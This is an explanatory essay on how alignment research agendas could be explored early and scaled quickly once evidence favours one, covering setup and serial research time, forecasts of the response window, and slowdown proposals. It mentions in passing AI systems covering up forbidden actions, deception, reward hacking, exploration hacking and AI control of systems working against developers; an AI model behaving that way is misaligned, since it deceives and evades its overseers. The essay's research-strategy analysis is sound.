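# Preparing AI alignment research so that it can be scaled up quickly once evidence favours one approach

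## Why late concentration depends on earlier preparation

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They adjust a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, until it does well on training data, but that does not determine how the system will act elsewhere. Checking a system's behaviour also gets harder as the system improves. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to a chess novice struggling to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) lists unwanted behaviour that Claude and other systems have recently shown, including cyber exploits against real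 people and computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

An alignment agenda is a research programme that develops one idea of how to align AI systems. Researchers working on scalable oversight, for example, look for ways to supervise an AI system whose work people cannot check directly. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for than false ones. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the components inside a network compute, so that they might catch a dishonest system by its internal activity. Theoretical work on agents, usually called agent foundations, uses mathematics and philosophy to clarify ideas such as agency and optimisation, in the hope of providing a basis for plans to align systems far more capable than people.

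*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, covers more than seventy research agendas. It lists 33 publications from the year on reverse-engineering networks, ten on agent foundations and six on debate. It also estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do the routine work of adjusting models' outputs, which most of the industry funds. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the counts are rough. Still, they suggest that the present spread of effort is due more to what companies need for their products than to any judgement about which agenda will work.

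### Exploring first and concentrating later

No one yet knows which agenda will prove right, in part because no one knows how hard alignment is, and an agenda that would be enough at one level of difficulty may be useless at another. Anthropic sorted the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. The company expected to make good progress at the easier end of this range by refining existing methods, and thought interpretability was the most promising approach at the harder end. In the pessimistic scenarios, no technique works, and the useful research is research that shows this clearly enough to stop development.

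Late concentration is a response to uncertainty about how hard alignment is and which research agendas will succeed. Funders and research leads first support several agendas at modest scale and collect evidence on both questions. Later, when a trigger (an agreed observation or decision) occurs, they move most alignment effort onto the one or few agendas that the evidence favours. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives examples of possible evidence. Persistent trouble with deception, or with reward hacking (a system earning a high score without doing the intended task), would suggest that alignment is hard, while remedies that keep working as models grow would suggest that it is easier. Supporting a broad range of agendas early also matters because, as *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* points out, an approach that would have worked can go untried when some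 researchers think it doomed and others think it overkill.

Toby Ord made a general case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He observed that distant problems are hard to see clearly, so early work may address the wrong problem, take the wrong approach to the right one, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But he was assuming that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and the penalty for working early should shrink as the danger gets closer. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

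Interpretability is a recent example of why it can help to wait before concentrating on one approach. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide from September 2026, recounts how researchers in 2023 learned to read combinations of neurons as concepts, and how tens of millions of dollars followed. By 2024 and 2025 they were disappointed with the method. Techniques that had worked on simplified networks failed on real language models, teams mapping the same network produced different maps, and attempts at practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Over the past year Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If the whole field had concentrated on the 2023 method, it would have spent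 the following years reversing that decision. But the disappointing evidence came from people doing the research, at considerable expense, and the field would learn very little by waiting without such exploration.

The plan's weak point is that the evidence may come too late to use. Google DeepMind is fairly hopeful about this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allows for deferring some risks until more evidence exists about the relevant capabilities. It argues that capability does not usually jump when its inputs grow smoothly, so developers should foresee a deferred risk in time to develop mitigations, as long as safety research speeds up alongside AI progress. Anthropic was less sure, writing that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot" and that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

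Training on human feedback rewards good behaviour where people can recognise it, so a flawed method may appear sound until the system's work becomes too hard for people to judge. But deception and other failures may well appear in crude forms in weaker systems, where researchers can study them early. Some failures could stay hidden while others show up early. Ord expects uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive to last until events are close, which leaves time only for "knee-jerk responses", though he is not writing about alignment as such. Even if progress is smooth and failures appear early, a warning that comes a year ahead is useful only if the response takes less than a year.

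### The time available and the time needed

The response window runs from when evidence justifies concentrating on one approach to when developers need results. Setup time and serial research time must fit inside it. Setup time is the time spent planning, recruiting, training and building before the chosen research can run at full scale. Serial research time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, however many people are available.

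Suppose, for illustration, that the window is 18 months, setup takes 10 and the serial research takes 12. If the research cannot begin until setup is complete, the results arrive four months late. If setup takes only two months, the same research, done at the same speed, finishes with four months to spare. In practice, some research can start during setup, so adding the two durations somewhat overstates the total.

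Extra money does little to speed up work that must be done in sequence. Ord used the example of a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next, and Nate Soares has since made the same argument about alignment research. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other he considered, since the business examples he knew of ran to a couple of years at most. Much of the setup, by contrast, can be done while the evidence is still unclear. A team can write a plan or negotiate access to a model early, and late concentration depends on this preparation. An agenda is shovel-ready when it is prepared well enough that added people, compute (computing power) and money can be put to productive use within weeks.

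Even eliminating setup time is not enough if the serial research alone takes longer than the window. The remaining options are then to start the research earlier or to lengthen the window. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, favours the second option in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. A slower pace and a shorter setup both leave more time for research, so a strategist who doubts that companies will slow down has more reason to prepare.

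### Exploring, preparing and scaling

Exploring an agenda means doing enough of its research to produce evidence about whether it works. For debate, a team might run small experiments to see whether judges end up believing the honest side, and whether they still do when the debaters are stronger.

Preparing to scale means reducing the time it would take to start a larger programme, which may never happen. For debate, that would involve writing down which experiments a team ten times the size should run and in what order, assembling the questions, software and models for them, and finding people who could do the work. This preparation succeeds if it would let the larger programme start quickly, even if debate later turns out not to work.

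Scaling up debate means committing hundreds of people and a large share of the available compute to it, which makes them unavailable to other agendas.

Exploration and preparation overlap, because exploration produces code and experienced people that a larger programme can use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is partly exploration and partly preparation. A safety case sketch outlines the argument that an AI system is safe and marks the unproven steps as research problems. The paper names five areas for further research and says that very little is known about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying out behaviour that training would reinforce. This list shows newcomers where the gaps are, but to start within weeks they would also need an ordered list of tasks and the materials to do them.

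Funders who confuse these activities can make the expensive mistake of assuming that a well-explored agenda is ready to grow. After years of good papers, an agenda may still depend on the undocumented knowledge of four people whose code runs only on their own machines. Funders can also make the opposite mistake of treating the best-prepared agenda as the chosen one simply because they have already spent money on it.

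Anthropic is currently scaling up its safety work across the board, without choosing one agenda. Amodei set out the company's voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Barkha Mathur, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees onto alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. This is not late concentration in the full sense, but it raises the same practical issue, because how much a hundred newcomers can contribute in six weeks depends heavily on what has been prepared before they arrive.

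### Tyre's question about "final crunch time"

Eli Tyre's LessWrong post *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021) starts from a claim Tyre had sometimes heard, that most alignment work will happen in the last few years or months before artificial general intelligence, when researchers can experiment on systems much like the ones they need to align. Tyre called this period "final crunch time" and asked what follows if the claim is true. The main job of the earlier years would then be to equip whoever does the work at the end.

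Tyre first suggested that alignment researchers would need to work at the leading edge of AI, in positions where their results could reach the systems that companies deploy. Tyre also imagined a "sandbox" in which researchers could quickly try different network designs and training schemes with a full set of interpretability tools. Tyre further suggested that researchers could learn the relevant fields beforehand, practise adopting perhaps one new AI tool a month, find out how much rest they work best on, and learn to stay steady under extreme pressure.

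The replies were in some ways more practical. One reader described "fire drills", an idea discussed at the research group AI Impacts, in which staff would spend a day or a week acting as though they had just heard an alarming announcement. The group had never got round to trying one. The same reader proposed official lists of known safety problems and strategies, which anyone could use to check a developer's reasons for calling a system safe. Another wanted a network of people who would switch to alignment work only once someone declared crunch time. That reader also asked who would declare it and on what grounds, and warned that without prior agreement, arguing about this could use up much of the time available. Someone else suggested that help might come from neighbouring fields, since BioNTech had been working on cancer before it developed a Covid vaccine.

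Tyre offered the list as brainstorming. Much of it concerns the readiness of individuals, and it says little about how to tell whether the preparation was sufficient. It also covers preparation for an intense period of work in general, whereas late concentration adds a choice among agendas. Much of the preparation has to happen before that choice.

### What there is to prepare

Late concentration depends on five kinds of preparation. Research plans set out the questions, the experiments and their order in enough detail for a team new to the agenda to begin. Model organisms are AI models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw in order to test methods for finding or removing it. Evaluation suites are sets of tasks and scoring rules for measuring what AI models can do or tend to do. Infrastructure is the compute, software and model access that the research will need. The fifth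 kind is a supply of researchers, engineers and managers who have the necessary training and can move to the chosen approach once evidence favours it.

It is unclear how much of this preparation can be specified before an agenda is chosen. Ord argued that general-purpose resources such as money and influence hold their value well under uncertainty, because people can use them for whatever the final steps turn out to be. That favours preparing things that every agenda could use. Yet a research plan loose enough to suit debate, interpretability and agent foundations would save a new team hardly any time. If most of the useful preparation is common to all the candidates, funders can prepare for them together at moderate cost. If most of it is specific to each agenda, funders must either pay for several sets and expect to discard most of them, or pick a favourite early and give up much of what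 they hoped to gain by waiting.

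## Working out how much time preparation has to save

In the 18-month illustration above, setup was a single block of time. In practice, some parts of setup happen in parallel, and this affects which kinds of preparation save any time.

Let P be the months a new team spends on planning, H the months it spends recruiting and training people, and B the months it spends building test models and tools. S is the serial research time and W is the response window. A team needs a plan before it knows whom to hire and what to build. It can then hire and build at once, so only the slower of the two holds up the research. Late concentration can succeed only if

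P + max(H, B) + S ≤ W,

where max(H, B) means whichever of H and B is larger. The left side is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the earliest possible finishing date.

The figures below are invented. All are in months, and the window W is 24.

| Case | P | H | B | S | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 26 | 2 months late |
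| Prepared | 1 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 6 months to spare |
| Unprepared, longer research | 4 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 36 | 12 months late |
| Prepared, longer research | 1 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 28 | 4 months late |

In the first case preparation has to save two months. Writing the plan in advance would be enough on its own, since cutting P to 1 brings the total to 23 months. Ready-made test models alone would save nothing, because cutting B from 6 to 2 still leaves the team waiting for its recruits and the total at 26. Cutting H from 8 to 3 saves only two months, since building then becomes the slower task. A funder should therefore start by shortening whichever task is on the critical path, then switch when another task replaces it.

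Preparation can remove at most the 12 months of setup, while S shrinks only if some of the research starts before the trigger. If a team had already completed the first six months of the longer programme, the prepared total would fall from 28 months to 22. Exploration sometimes shortens S in this way, when its experiments happen to be the first steps of the chain. But some steps cannot start early, because the models they require do not exist yet. This is why Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree.

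A planner who uses average durations in the formula will also tend to underestimate the total. Suppose hiring and building are each equally likely to take four months or eight, independently of each other. Each takes six months on average. But the research can start after four months only if both take four months, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it has to wait eight months, so the average wait is seven.

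### Whether more people can shorten the research

The test treats S as fixed, however many people join. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, used a toy model to illustrate why that might be so. Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on simultaneously, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thought 1,800 people over ten years more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The remaining 100 person-years come in four chunks that no one can complete in less than 25 years each. With 184 people, 180 would run out of work after five years, and the job would still take 25.

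Soares was arguing against researchers who justify work on AI capabilities by its side benefits for alignment. He pointed out that if advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal even if doing so yields all 900 person-years of parallel work. The same arithmetic limits late concentration, because a large, well-prepared workforce could complete those 900 person-years and still be decades short on the work that can't be done in parallel.

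Soares's numbers are made up, but he gave reasons for expecting a lot of serial work. He doubted that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of solitary rethinking. He also thought that technical fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, which last until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it afresh. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes. These examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and Soares expected the proportion of serial work to vary across alignment. Many people can observe the behaviour of current models at once, while theoretical work on minds and optimisation is much harder to divide. S therefore differs between agendas, and the one the evidence favours may not fit in the window.

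In another post, Soares claimed that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". If they did, a team of highly skilled people could finish in about a quarter of the time by quadrupling in size. In his experience, a capable newcomer usually starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. This is a problem for late concentration, which needs hundreds of people to work on someone else's idea. The pattern may partly reflect a field with few agreed problems, in which the people who stand out are those who found their own.

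One reader of the toy model objected that mathematics and theory are almost uniquely serial. Engineering is usually much easier to divide among people, as the speed of wartime technology suggests. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, though a field that had worked out how to make it one could probably employ an enormous number of engineers in parallel. Late concentration is a bet that the field will have worked this out for at least one agenda by the time of the trigger. The UK AI Security Institute is more hopeful and holds that many subproblems of alignment are already suitable for parallel work.

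A further objection was that putting serial work first assumes someone knows which serial work matters. If that knowledge depends on the results of parallel research, the distinction is much less useful for setting priorities. This seems right, and it supports exploring several agendas early. A 25-year chain of reasoning is of little use if it starts from the wrong question, and small parallel experiments may be the best way to find that out, although they do not shorten the chain that starts from the right one.

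Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives a more general account of the limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory with twice the inputs can at least do the same thing twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and recombine the results. He therefore treats effective research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the "parallelization technology" for using it all at once.

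Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to speed up production. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. So at any moment only a limited amount of parallel effort is useful, but better tools raise that limit. Trammell identifies two constraints in AI research. First, some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or similar advances shorten each experiment. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's plans and learn from one another's results.

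This qualifies the conclusion that preparation does not change S. A tool that lets a team run ten tests at once instead of one after another shortens the serial research, and someone can build it before the trigger. How much time such tools would save in alignment is unknown. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question even for AI research in general. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and recording when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

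If AI agents do much of the alignment research, H should shrink most. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of a model currently also share biases, so a thousand of them may overlook the same mistake. The ceiling also applies to AI companies' capabilities research, and if it slows that research, W gets longer.

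Where extra effort does save time, each further saving costs more. The economist F. M. Scherer studied this with M. J. Peck in US weapons programmes in the early 1960s. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts their finding that a project could finish sooner if managers assigned more talent to it, but that each addition saved less time than the last. Managers could also start a test before they had learned everything useful from the previous one, or pursue several approaches at once in case some failed. All of these cost more, and a more valuable result justifies spending more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told them there was no trade-off because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he mainly had in mind overheads, which add up the longer a project runs.

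Scherer also works through an example by another economist, Richard Nelson. An air force wants a new fighter and must first build and fly a prototype, which takes 20 months and costs $10 million. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case development takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it takes another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the project takes an average of 58 months and $90 million. With two prototypes at once, the averages fall to 50.8 months and $88 million, because the second often spares the air force from developing a bad design. Adding more prototypes saves more time but raises the cost. Building them one at a time, up to three, and stopping at the first good one is cheaper at $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months.

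The air force needs at least 40 months, however many prototypes it builds, because it has to fly one before development can start. If it had flown them before an emergency began, it would need only 20 more months to finish a good design. For the same reason, late concentration involves testing several alignment agendas before the window opens.

Testing several approaches also protects against an early favourite that fails. In December 1941, US officials considered the centrifuge one of the two most promising ways to produce material for an atomic bomb. By November 1942 it had proved intractable and they had cancelled its production plant. The project could continue because they were also funding other methods. This protection can be expensive. Each of the five methods they first supported was expected to cost about $100 million.

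### How long the window might be

The window could plausibly end when a "superhuman AI researcher" arrives, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After that, AI systems could design their successors with little human involvement.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast in November 2026 that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.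 From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive earlier model.

Simple extrapolations of several trends gave them dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

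The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed his prediction back to "around 2030". By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that fully automates software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of the METR report. Any preparation plan based on a single date would have needed rewriting several times. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow or if it fails when events take longer.

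These dates set only an upper limit on W, because the window opens when the evidence arrives. If decisive evidence had come at the start of December 2026 and developers needed results by the end of 2027, W would be 13 months. The invented programme, with 14 months of serial research, would fail even if it needed no setup. With a window of 30 months, it would succeed without any preparation. Preparation changes whether the programme succeeds only when the window is between 18 months, the total time with preparation, and 26 months, the total without it, although it also brings results sooner in longer windows. To judge what preparation is worth, a funder should estimate how likely the window is to fall in that range.

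### Lengthening the window

Slower AI development would push back the end of the window. Amodei favours a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. His company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these waiting periods would gain, and how much Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run would. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a more drastic measure, which would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027.

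| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

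Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he suspects the first is slightly too low. The figures for the longer waiting period rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Still, the table suggests that the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much time it gains. Six weeks without a new training run add only days, because the company's other research continues.

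In the invented example with 14 months of research, a two-month slowdown would give the unprepared plan enough time. With 24 months of research, the unprepared plan needs 12 more months and the prepared plan needs four. A year's delay from a compute cap would be enough for both, though only just enough for the unprepared plan. The 60–90-day waiting period might be enough for the prepared plan if developers could wait until the later milestone for results. Preparation therefore makes a modest slowdown more useful.

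How long a slowdown should be depends on how much serial research remains. Amodei calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, even if AI helps with the research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, would have the US and China pause frontier development for a couple of years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, proposes an international halt until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed safely, which might take decades of research. These proposals rest on very different guesses about S, which nobody has measured.

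One country can lengthen the window only so far. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. On that view, a US slowdown also slows China, so the US would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is similarly optimistic because the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. These arguments support a slowdown of months better than one of many years, which Lifland thinks would probably require an international agreement. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also face a legal obstacle, because a court could treat the deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which US antitrust law forbids, according to the law firm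 Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

A slowdown can itself take time to set up. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could impose a simple pause almost immediately, but that preparation would make a slowdown more effective and less costly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a more selective approach, which sets danger thresholds and moves resources away from the riskiest research once a company crosses one. They say this will be impossible without preparation now, and they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms. Officials who count on a slowdown to make up for slow research preparation may therefore have to prepare the slowdown too, unless they are willing to settle for a simple pause.

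### Deadlines when the productivity of safety research is unknown

Lengthening the window helps only if researchers use the time productively, and nobody knows how productive they will be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) considers a regulator who faces this uncertainty and wants to make two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of humans irreversibly losing control of AI. The second is a deadline for reaching each level of AI capability, so that a rival country does not overtake. Gan concludes that the regulator can guarantee both only by ruling out very low productivity.

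In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of all later AI systems. Let h be the monthly hazard of the final system without any safety knowledge, and c the ceiling. The research must reduce the hazard by a factor of h/c. If r is the fastest rate at which knowledge can grow, and a is the productivity of safety research relative to a central estimate, the minimum time is

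ln(h/c) / (a × r).

In Gan's main scenario, h is 2.82 and c is 0.0492, so the hazard has to fall about 57-fold, or by 5.8 halvings. At the central estimate of productivity (a = 1), with all of a lab's compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months available, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus the 12 months of delay that the deadline permits. If productivity is below 0.57 of the central estimate, the reduction takes more than 30 months even with all compute devoted to safety, so no rule can both reduce the hazard enough and meet the deadline.

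The minimum leaves no compute for building the AI system, so Gan also looks for a policy that would work. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its normal development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so that path needs only 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and the lab spends the rest on safety. The lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central estimate. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if the lab develops at full speed in the central scenario. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the central estimate.

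The numbers are illustrative, because Gan takes the 75% risk, the 18 months and the permitted delay from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The scenario also assumes sharply diminishing returns, so a lab that raises the share of its compute devoted to safety 20-fold, from 5% to 100%, learns only 2.7 times as fast. But the dependence on productivity would hold with other figures. Gan advises regulators to measure how much safety research reduces the hazard, because evidence that rules out low productivity makes the two promises easier to keep.

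Gan also tests whether a 12-month pause for safety research should come at the beginning. Starting then is best if early knowledge keeps its value as AI systems improve. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge stops applying to later systems, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. However, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, and the hazard may pass the ceiling before the pause begins. These results give some support for starting serial research early even when better models are on the way, provided that much of what researchers learn carries over.

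The model has no setup time, so the lab can switch all its compute to safety research on the first day. If safety research instead continued only at its usual rate during setup, the setup times from the invented example would raise the minimum productivity from 0.57 of the central estimate to about 0.77 with 12 months of setup, or about 0.63 with four months.

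## Deciding what to prepare before the agenda is known

A funder who wants to shorten setup has to start paying for things before anyone knows which agenda will use them. But agendas that disagree about how to align an AI system may still need the same computers, models and skills to test their ideas, so some of this spending will be useful whichever one the evidence favours. The funder can identify it in four steps:

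1. List the agendas that the evidence might plausibly come to favour.
2. List what a large new team would need in its first six months on each.
3. Mark the needs that several agendas share.
4. Rank the items by how much each improves the chance of finishing on time, compared with its cost.

Looking further ahead than six months is rarely worthwhile, because a team's later needs depend on its first results.

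### Listing the candidates and their needs

Published surveys supply a first list of candidates. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists about seventy agendas, and its companion page, *Methodology*, explains that work can be grouped into an agenda because it shares methods, aims or just a circle of collaborators. Such categories change quickly. The 2024 review separated attempts to control AI systems from attempts to understand them, while the 2025 review mainly separated methods that look inside a model from methods that do not. It is therefore safer to organise preparations around pieces of work, such as training a model to conceal a goal and then searching for it, than around named agendas.

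The reviewers also guessed how hard a version of the alignment problem each agenda is meant to solve. They tagged AI control as "worst-case". This agenda tries to get useful work safely out of systems that may be working against their developers. A funder can use these tags to avoid choosing five candidates that would all fail in the same circumstances.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a shorter list, *Our priority research areas*, ordered roughly from the most theoretical subjects to the most empirical. AISI warns readers not to treat the level of detail as a sign of importance, since some entries are fuller only because it and its collaborators have worked on them more. A funder who copies such a list may prepare most thoroughly for the areas that are already described best, which could later bias the choice of agenda.

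The closest thing to an inventory of researchers' needs covers access to AI models. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted 66 safety papers by research area, recorded how the researchers had interacted with the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers about what they needed. The table shows the forms of access that stood out in each area. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A model family is a set of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. Activations are the values a network computes while it processes an input, and gradients indicate how training would adjust the network.

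| Form of access | Training for better behaviour | Evaluations | Interpretability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sampling of outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Sometimes | | Yes |
| Model families | Yes | Yes | | |
| Facts about design and training | Yes | To explain results | Yes | |
| Inspecting and changing weights and activations | | | Yes | |
| Inspecting gradients | | | | Yes |

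A blank cell means only that the access did not stand out. Debate would add rows to this matrix, such as questions with known answers and human judges. Agent foundations is mainly theoretical, so nearly all of its cells would be blank.

Automated sampling, the only row that all four areas share, is also the easiest to supply, because anyone can buy it from a commercial service. Model weights are harder to get because developers guard them closely. The number of agendas that use an item is therefore a poor guide to how much preparation it needs. The survey dates from 2023 and methods have changed since, but any such matrix could have the same problem.

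### How much a funder can specify in advance

Components also differ in how fully anyone can describe them today. They fall into four groups.

Before the agenda is known, a funder could already fully specify and order compute contracts, credits for commercial AI models, software for running experiments and a basic course in language-model research. The Alignment Project, a funding programme involving UK AISI, already offers researchers from many disciplines cloud computing, credits for commercial AI models and support from an experienced alignment researcher.

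Shared training software is also worth preparing in advance. In *AlignTune*, Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) describe how experiments become hard to reproduce when workflows are split between separate tools and improvised connecting code. Their toolkit provides one interface to two training libraries, so a team can switch between them and still make controlled comparisons.

Access to the best AI models belongs in this group if researchers want to use them as assistants. In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that outside safety organisations should have models as good as those that AI company employees use, because the extra AI labour would be valuable whatever they used it for. Nardo thinks this might be better than increasing those organisations' staff tenfold. One reader replied that studying a model differs from using it and depends more on things like fine-tuning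 and a view of the model's internals, so the right terms of access vary with the agenda.

**Some components can be specified as templates**, with a fixed form and a blank to fill in later. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an evaluation tool of this kind. A researcher names one behaviour, such as self-preservation, and the software generates many scenarios that might bring it out, then measures how often and how severely it occurs. The results correlated strongly with the team's own judgements and reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones.

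A developer and an outside evaluator could also agree on a level of access now and specify the model later. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels they could use, based on what evaluators can do with a model, what they learn about it and how much time they get.

**Some details can be specified only once someone has chosen an agenda.** These include the order of the first experiments, the questions for debaters to argue about and the exact flaw to build into a model organism. A team can still prepare them early by assuming that a particular agenda will be chosen. That may be worth the money, but the value of the work depends on that assumption being right.

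**Some research depends on AI systems that do not yet exist.** Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One was interested in how models keep track of variables, for instance after a user has told them that x stands for a certain word. The leading commercial models could do this easily, but the open ones that the researcher could examine struggled, which raised doubts about whether their mechanisms were worth studying. Nor can anyone map the internals of a network before it is trained. The main work has to wait until then, but a funder can meanwhile reserve compute, negotiate access and give people practice on earlier models.

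Any list of what a future team will need will leave something out. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that granting access by priority field can shut out useful but unforeseen contributions. A sensible plan therefore leaves part of any access agreement or compute budget unassigned.

### Rating components against several futures

Governments have a similar problem when they prepare for emergencies they cannot predict. One answer, common in defence and homeland security, is capability-based planning, in which planners ask what they would need to be able to do across many possible crises instead of preparing for the most likely one. The UK's experience shows why this can be wise. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

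In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control of an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats, and cyber threats. For each kind, they varied three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as cutting off compute.

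Raters then judge each capability in each scenario, starting with three pass-or-fail questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.

The ratings stay separate, so a government can apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed, it is at least partly effective and its side effects are not severe. Under the "worst case" rule, it counts only in scenarios that threaten human existence, and only if it is at least partly effective and has no substitute. A capability's priority depends on the share of scenarios in which it counts.

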